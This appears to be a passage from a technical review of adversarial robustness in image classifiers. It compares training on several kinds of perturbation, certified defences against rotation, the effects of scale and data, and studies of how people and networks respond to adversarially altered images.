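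Raw accuracies would not be comparable across attacks of different strength, so the benchmark converts them into a score:

score = 100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies at six attack strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies reached by training on that same attack)

A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as a standard network trained on the attack itself. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks.

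| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 8/255 and L2 9.4 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

L-infinity training at a moderate radius triples the average score, so it provides some general protection. Increasing the radius past 8/255 further improves the network's resistance to the attack it trains on but weakens its resistance to the others. Kang and colleagues describe this as fitting L-infinity distortions at the expense of generalisation.

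L2 training at size 9.4 scored eight points higher on the unforeseen attacks than L-infinity training at 8/255, but three points lower on both L-infinity changes and clean images. It improved the results for every unforeseen attack except Fog, which fits the low-frequency explanation. All these attacks tried to make the classifier pick a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error at all, so untargeted versions would probably lower the accuracies.

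### Patches, physical objects and unrestricted changes

A patch attacker can repaint a small area of the picture in any colour or brightness. Kang and colleagues mention physical versions that put patches on stop signs or fool face recognition with altered spectacle frames. These attacks are awkward to include in a general benchmark because each needs a real object and applies to only one type of image.

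The L1 results suggest that L-infinity training offers little protection against patches. A five-by-five-pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 75 values and can have an L1 size of up to 75. Tramèr and Boneh's defended network kept only 16.4% accuracy against L1 changes about a tenth of that size. The comparison is loose, because an L1 attacker can pick the most vulnerable pixels anywhere in the picture, while the pixels in a patch must be side by side. A real sticker also has to work at different distances and angles, which makes the attack harder but adds rotations and shifts that L-infinity training does not cover.

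An attacker allowed unrestricted changes may alter an image in any way that leaves its content recognisable. In a simple case, Gilmer and colleagues drew lines across MNIST digits, which easily fooled a network that resists most L-infinity attacks. No certificate can cover such changes until someone defines exactly which altered images are allowed.

### Training on several kinds of change

The direct way to widen the protection is to train on more than one attack. Tramèr and Boneh attacked each CIFAR-10 training image with both L-infinity and L1 changes. They trained one model on whichever changed image had the higher loss, and another on both. In the last column of the table, an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks.

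| Training | L-infinity, 4/255 | L1, 7.84 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Higher loss of the two | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| Both | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |

If the two goals did not conflict, a single network could reach 66.2% in the last column. The best network falls five points short but does far better than the one trained on L-infinity attacks alone. Training on L-infinity changes together with rotations and shifts gave 65.7% against both, compared with 8.7% for training on L-infinity changes alone.

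Each kind of change added to training increases the computation. The L-infinity attack took 10 steps and the L1 attack took 20, so training on both takes about 63 forward passes per picture, compared with 23 for L-infinity alone.

Some conflict between protection against different kinds of change may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh use the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. A small L-infinity change reverses the weak features, and an L1 change of size 2 reverses the strong one. After the L-infinity attack, the strong feature of a class +1 input points to +1 and its weak features point to −1. A class −1 input looks exactly the same after the L1 attack. A classifier has to give both inputs the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, which is no better than always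 answering +1.

Real images may not behave like this, and Tramèr and Boneh say their task is much simpler than real data. The five-point shortfall on CIFAR-10 is much smaller than the theorem would predict. Both jointly trained networks classified all their training images correctly, so part of the shortfall may come from too little data, as it did for L-infinity training before researchers added generated images to the training data.

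MNIST was harder. A network trained on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together kept only 52.4% accuracy against all three. It had learned the same threshold as before, so the gradient attacks used in training missed its weaknesses. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that need no gradient, or extending certified training to several norms, and expect both to take a lot of computation.

A network that withstands each kind of change separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them. Splitting the attack budget between a rotation and an L-infinity change lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear score, a mixture of two norm-limited changes never does more harm than the worse of the two alone. The networks seem close enough to linear near real images for this to hold roughly.

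*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) presents MSD, another method for training on several norms. Its comparison with Tramèr and Boneh's networks left out random restarts of the attacks, in the belief that Tramèr and Boneh had not used any. Their paper reports 20 restarts on CIFAR-10, so the comparison may favor MSD.

Adding norms to training also does little against attacks the model wasn't trained on. In Kang and colleagues' table, training on L2 and L-infinity changes together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the average score for unforeseen attacks by 0.1. Across all the settings they tried, joint training scored 50.9 at best, compared with 50.7 for L2 alone.

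### Perceptual distances

If a distance matched human perception, there would be no need for a separate limit on each kind of change. LPIPS, a common approximation, passes two pictures through a trained network and compares their internal features, so a slight warp can count as a small change even if many pixel values change a lot. Adversarial training can then use the worst picture within a chosen distance.

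A perceptual attack takes more computation than an L-infinity attack. Each step needs a gradient through the network that computes the distance, and no simple clipping rule returns a picture to the allowed region. An attacker who fools that network can also make a large change count as a small one. A proof for a perceptual region has to bound both the classifier and the distance network at once. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues proved that a perfect distance would already solve the classification task.

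### Guarantees for rotations

Training on rotated and shifted pictures works well against those changes. At each step, Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training. Accuracy under the worst of 775 combinations rose from 2.80% to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.42% to 52.76% on ImageNet, and accuracy on unchanged ImageNet pictures did not fall. Taking the classifier's most common answer over several randomly transformed copies of each picture raised the best results to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

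The grid tests only angles two degrees apart, so none of these figures is a guarantee. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a classifier often form several separate ranges, so a classifier could fail at an angle between two that it passes.

A verifier can close the gaps by splitting the range of angles into pieces and proving each one, but a simple version of this needs many pieces. Suppose a network has an L-infinity certificate of 2/255 at the middle of each piece, and neighbouring pixels differ by up to 100 levels. A change of two levels then corresponds to a movement of 0.02 pixels. The corner of a CIFAR-10 image is 22 pixels from the centre and moves that far when the image turns by 0.05 degrees. Each piece can therefore extend only 0.05 degrees on either side of its middle, so covering 60 degrees takes almost 600 pieces. Also allowing shifts of up to three pixels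 in both directions raises the number to at least 13 million. A verifier that tracks how the pixels move together could use larger pieces.

Randomised smoothing can also use random rotation angles in place of pixel noise. The radius formula stays the same but gives a range of angles. If the random angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the winning label gets at least 99% of the votes, the certified range is about 23 degrees in either direction. There is no division by √n, because the attacker controls one angle rather than thousands of pixel values.

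The proof assumes that turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives the same result as turning it by 15. With real images this is only approximately true, because each turn blends neighbouring pixels and cuts off the corners. A valid certificate must include a bound on that error, which takes more computation and shrinks the certified range. It also covers only the transformations it was computed for, so a certificate for rotation gives no guarantee against L-infinity changes, fog or patches.

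### Whether larger models and datasets help

Making a defended network larger can improve its accuracy under one type of attack with little or no improvement under others. In Singh and colleagues' results, moving from ViT-S to ViT-B raised accuracy by 6.6 points under L-infinity attacks, 5.9 under L2 and 5.4 under L1. Moving from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, both with convolutional stems, raised accuracy by 6.7 points under L-infinity but only 0.7 under L2, and lowered it by 1.2 under L1. Each larger network has between three and four times as many weights as its smaller version.

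Adding ordinary training data helps a little. Kang and colleagues compared two versions of ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, neither of which had adversarial training. The version that was also trained on about a billion images scored 19.0 on the unforeseen attacks, against 13.4 for the other. The gains came mostly from Fog, Snow and L1 changes. The L-infinity score rose only from 2.5 to 3.0.

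AugMix, which blends randomly distorted versions of each training picture, achieved more without extra photographs. It raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy by about a point. The new score is still far below the 42 that L-infinity training reached, but the two are not strictly comparable because the adversarially trained networks learned only the 100 test classes. Kang and colleagues did not combine AugMix or the billion images with adversarial training.

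## How the result compares with human vision

People recognise a cat in fog, in a sketch or behind a fence without training on such pictures, whereas defended classifiers resist mostly the kinds of change used in their training. To compare the two, researchers alter a set of pictures, have people and networks label them from the same list, and compare each group's accuracy with its accuracy on the originals.

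The comparison with human vision depends heavily on how researchers choose the alterations. Fog isn't designed to fool either people or networks. Researchers compute an adversarial change from one network's gradients, so it is a much harder test for that network than for people or other networks.

### Everyday alterations

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers on six kinds of alteration, without any norm limit or gradient-based attack:

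- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a semi-transparent pattern of circles, modelled on the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots
- a more adjustable family of semi-transparent polygon patterns
- a new background, either black or noisy, behind the cut-out object
- the noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions of ImageNet-C
- paintings, sketches, embroidery and other renditions from a collection called ImageNet-R

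For each kind of alteration, they measured a failure rate, which is the share of a classifier's correctly labelled pictures that it gets wrong after the alteration. ImageNet-R has no unaltered originals, so they estimated its rate from ordinary photographs of the same classes.

On average across the six kinds, ResNet-50 failed on nearly half of the pictures, while DINOv2-G, a network with 1.1 billion weights that learned from 142 million unlabelled pictures, failed on 10.3%, the lowest rate.

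Across the 36 models, the failure rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in weights. But larger models usually train on more data, so these figures partly count the same effect twice. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the difference was only 0.46 points for data and 12.5 points for weights.

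The 0.46 may be too low, because the models also differ in design and data quality. Two of the CLIP models have the same design and method of selecting data, but one was trained on 400 million pictures and the other on 2.5 billion. Their failure rates are 27.1% and 24.3%, which works out to a drop of about 3.5 points for a tenfold increase in data. By either estimate, more data alone closes the gap very slowly.

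In the human test, six people labelled 25 pictures at each of four opacities of one polygon pattern, choosing among ten classes with no time limit. Opacity runs from 0 to 255, so a pattern at 128 hides about half of the picture's contrast. The networks labelled the whole ten-class dataset.

| | Opacity 0 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 100.00% | 97.33% | 96.00% | 93.33% |
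| ResNet-50 | 99.90% | 89.32% | 52.05% | 26.17% |
| ResNet-50, trained on similar patterns | 99.85% | 99.13% | 97.43% | 87.16% |
| DINOv2-B | 99.97% | 99.26% | 95.82% | 86.52% |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.34% | 96.31% | 87.36% | 69.12% |
| ViT-B-16 | 99.72% | 98.24% | 90.04% | 59.49% |

The paper's figures show people beating all the models only on the strongest pattern, although it concludes that they do so consistently. At opacity 64, three of the five networks were more accurate than people, and at 96 the specially trained ResNet-50 still was. The human figures come from 150 answers per level, so the six-point lead at opacity 128 depends on ten human errors. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also notes that the gap between people and machines has been narrowing as networks and datasets grow, and that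 machines now surpass people on some kinds of noise.

Training on a list of changes helped the ResNet-50. Half of its extra training pictures carried a related pattern at opacity 64. It then coped with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but did much worse when the pattern had colours it had not trained on. People needed no such training, and DINOv2-B, which had none, did about as well as the specially trained ResNet-50.

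However, telling ten very different classes apart is an easy test. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the same pattern at opacity 128 makes DINOv2-B fail on 60.2% of the pictures it otherwise gets right. A low failure rate on these alterations also does not imply any resistance to PGD.

### People and the images that fooled the best network

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how people label adversarial images. Their record network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. Three team members labelled the attacked version of each of these images, in batches of 100 over several days, and marked their confidence as low or higher, then did the same with the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked versions too.

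The three people got about 64% of the attacked images right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, the team assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly under attack:

estimated human accuracy = (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

Here 1,675 is the average number of the other images that a person got right. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

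The team then looked for images that no longer fit their label. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were counted as invalid. For 39% of these (about 280), most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had made the image look like that class. The rest showed no clear object.

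| Images counted | Network | People, estimated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% | 16.75 points |
| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% | 16.97 points |

Leaving out the invalid images raises both accuracies by about six points and hardly changes the gap between them. Invalid images help explain why nobody can score 100% on this benchmark, but not why the network scores lower than people. The human figure on valid images also depends partly on how the team defined "valid", since they discarded the images that people tended to get wrong.

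The attack caused only some of the human errors. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the network fails most often on the unclear ones. The three people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. Under the same assumption about the other 7,371 images, their accuracy on the unaltered test set would be 96% or 97%. The attack would then account for roughly six of the 9.5 points of human error.

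Three raters are too few to show how much people differ. These three were also not typical, because they knew the dataset and knew that someone had altered the pictures. The team published some of the images as an online quiz to gather more answers.

The assumption that people would label all 7,371 images correctly favors people, and nobody checked it. Every 1% of those images that people would mislabel lowers the estimate by 0.74 percentage points.

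The biggest problem is that the attack had access to the network's gradients but not to anything comparable for people. The network scored 73.71% on images made to fool it (a white-box result), while people scored 90.46% on images made to fool something else (a transfer result). This difference alone changed the accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' networks by about 14 points. For the same reason, Bartoldson and colleagues warn that GPT-4's score doesn't mean it is more robust than their network. They add in a footnote that the human figures don't show how people would do on images designed to fool them, and they call the human estimates upper bounds.

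The 280 deceptive images are stronger evidence than the estimated accuracies, because with nine wrong classes to choose from, people would rarely agree with the network's mistake by chance. In these images, a change of at most 8/255 moved both people and the network towards the same wrong answer, unlike in invariance attacks, which change what people see while the network keeps its label.

### Small changes that sway people

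Researchers had already found that adversarial changes can influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) could not compute a gradient through a brain, so they attacked ten networks at once and hoped that the changes would also affect people. They gave each network a first layer that imitates the eye by blurring the picture away from its centre. Each change could move a pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 radius. The changes were visible but did not normally alter what people saw in the picture when they had plenty of time to look.

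Thirty-eight people viewed each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise, and chose between two classes. As a control, the team turned each change upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its strength and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the object. The upside-down changes altered fewer than 1.5% of the labels from two networks kept for testing, while the upright changes fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

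| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the upside-down change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

A further experiment tested whether the changes did more than degrade the picture. People saw, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three groups, they picked the attack's target class more often than chance. The bias was significant in their fast answers but not in their slow ones.

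Veerabadran and colleagues report the size of the effect in a later paper. Their first experiment seems to use the same data as the earlier study, since the teams overlap and the same three groups have the same numbers of participants. The adversarial changes raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the upside-down control. The effect on people is real, but the same changes fooled most of the networks most of the time.

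Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect mostly disappears when people have more time to look. Both involve the brain's many feedback connections, which need time to act and which ordinary image networks lack. These connections may make people fundamentally more robust, or people may remain highly vulnerable, but only to changes that nobody can compute from a network without such connections. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, so it leaves open whether human vision proves that a robust classifier is possible.

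Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used changes of only 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not choose between them by identifying the object.

| Versions compared | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above chance |
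|---|---|---|
| Altered towards the true class, and away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Altered towards a wrong class, and the same change mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Altered towards two different wrong classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

People agreed with the networks about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This bias grew with the size of the change and appeared for every class tested. It shows that adversarial changes carry some information that people can use, but the experiment didn't test whether people misclassify the pictures, because participants never had to say what the pictures showed.

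Larger effects on people seem to require changes made using a robust network. Gaziv and colleagues, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), attacked adversarially trained networks and found small changes to natural photographs that strongly disrupted what people saw or steered them to a chosen category. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that human categories are stable against changes that small. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, people recover from attacks on ordinary networks if they have time, but may not recover from attacks on robust ones.

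Attacked images become harder for people to classify as defences improve, perhaps because adversarial training pushes a network towards features that people also use, such as broad shapes. To fool such a network, an attacker has to change those features, and people notice. A list of invalid images made with one network may therefore not suit the next.

People can sometimes guess how a network will mislabel a picture, even when they aren't fooled themselves. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this on synthetic patterns, altered digits and photographs in which the attack changed only 2% of the pixels, near the border. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a critique by Dujmović and others, who found that the agreement between people and networks was weak and depended on the choice of images. Guessing a network's answer is also a different task from naming the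 object.

### What a fair comparison would need

For a fair comparison, researchers would have to attack people as hard as they attack the network. No one can compute the gradient of a person's answer, and a black-box attack would need far more answers per picture than a volunteer can give.

Researchers can design an attack on human vision using a network as a substitute for the person. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Yuan and others, who trained a network to predict the responses of face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys and used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, though the changes were not subtle. A better model of human vision would allow a stronger attack, but if that attack failed, researchers still wouldn't know whether people are robust or the model is poor.

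There is also a theoretical reason to expect people to have adversarial examples. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and others that any classifier of high-dimensional inputs, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes some mistakes on random noise. People's examples need not be the same as a network's.

The easier way to compare people and the network fairly is to weaken the attack on the network. Researchers could make adversarial images with several other networks, then show the same images to people and to the defended network, so that both face a transfer attack. This would test both in the same way, though it would measure something less than worst-case robustness.

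Such a study should also draw its images at random from the whole test set, not just from the network's failures. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about one percentage point. One group of people should decide which attacked images still fit their label, and a different group should take the test, so that people aren't scored against their own answers. The study should also fix the viewing time, because it greatly changed the results of Elsayed and colleagues.

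Until someone runs such a study, the 17-point gap on CIFAR-10 is best treated as an upper estimate, because the gap against equally strong attacks could be much smaller. Still, people with time to look rarely misidentify photographs altered to fool an ordinary, undefended network, which misclassifies nearly all of them.

### Whether more human-like networks are more robust

If human vision is more robust, making networks more like it might make them more robust too. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this idea on 144 ImageNet classifiers in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They took 105 measures of similarity to biological vision from Brain-Score, a public collection of such tests. Neural measures compare a network's internal values with recordings from the visual cortex, mostly of primates. Behavioural measures compare the network's answers and mistakes with people's. Engineering measures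 record its accuracy on distorted or unusual pictures.

For each group of measures, the table gives the share of the variation in robust accuracy under AutoAttack that the group's average explains.

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Similarity to human vision in general therefore predicts very little. None of the three relationships is statistically significant at a radius of 1/255, and even that is a quarter of the usual radius for ImageNet. Hoak and colleagues chose small radii because most of these networks have no defence and would drop to zero accuracy at larger ones, leaving nothing to compare.

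Some individual measures predicted robustness better. At 1/255, the strongest neural predictor was similarity to how V2, an early area of the visual cortex, responds to natural textures, and the strongest engineering predictor was a preference for shape over texture, tested with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. But higher scores on many behavioural measures were associated with lower robustness at the two larger radii.

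These findings fit the idea that robust networks rely on broad shapes, but they don't show that copying human vision would make a network robust. The 105 measures and three radii give 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% test by chance if none were real. Hoak and colleagues found that the robust networks' scores cluster tightly, and take this as a sign that certain kinds of similarity lead to robustness. But some of the 144 networks had adversarial training, which could equally have produced both the robustness and the similar scores.

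VOne networks, the most direct attempt to copy biology, begin with a simulation of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Earlier work had reported that this made them more robust. Hoak and colleagues excluded all seven VOne networks from the study because AutoAttack could not run on them properly, and they suspect that gradient masking had inflated the earlier results. An adaptive attack on these networks would test the idea better than any of the correlations do.

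Even a network that matched human vision exactly might fail against a white-box attacker. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Guo and others in which adversarial attacks succeeded on individual neurons in the primate visual system.
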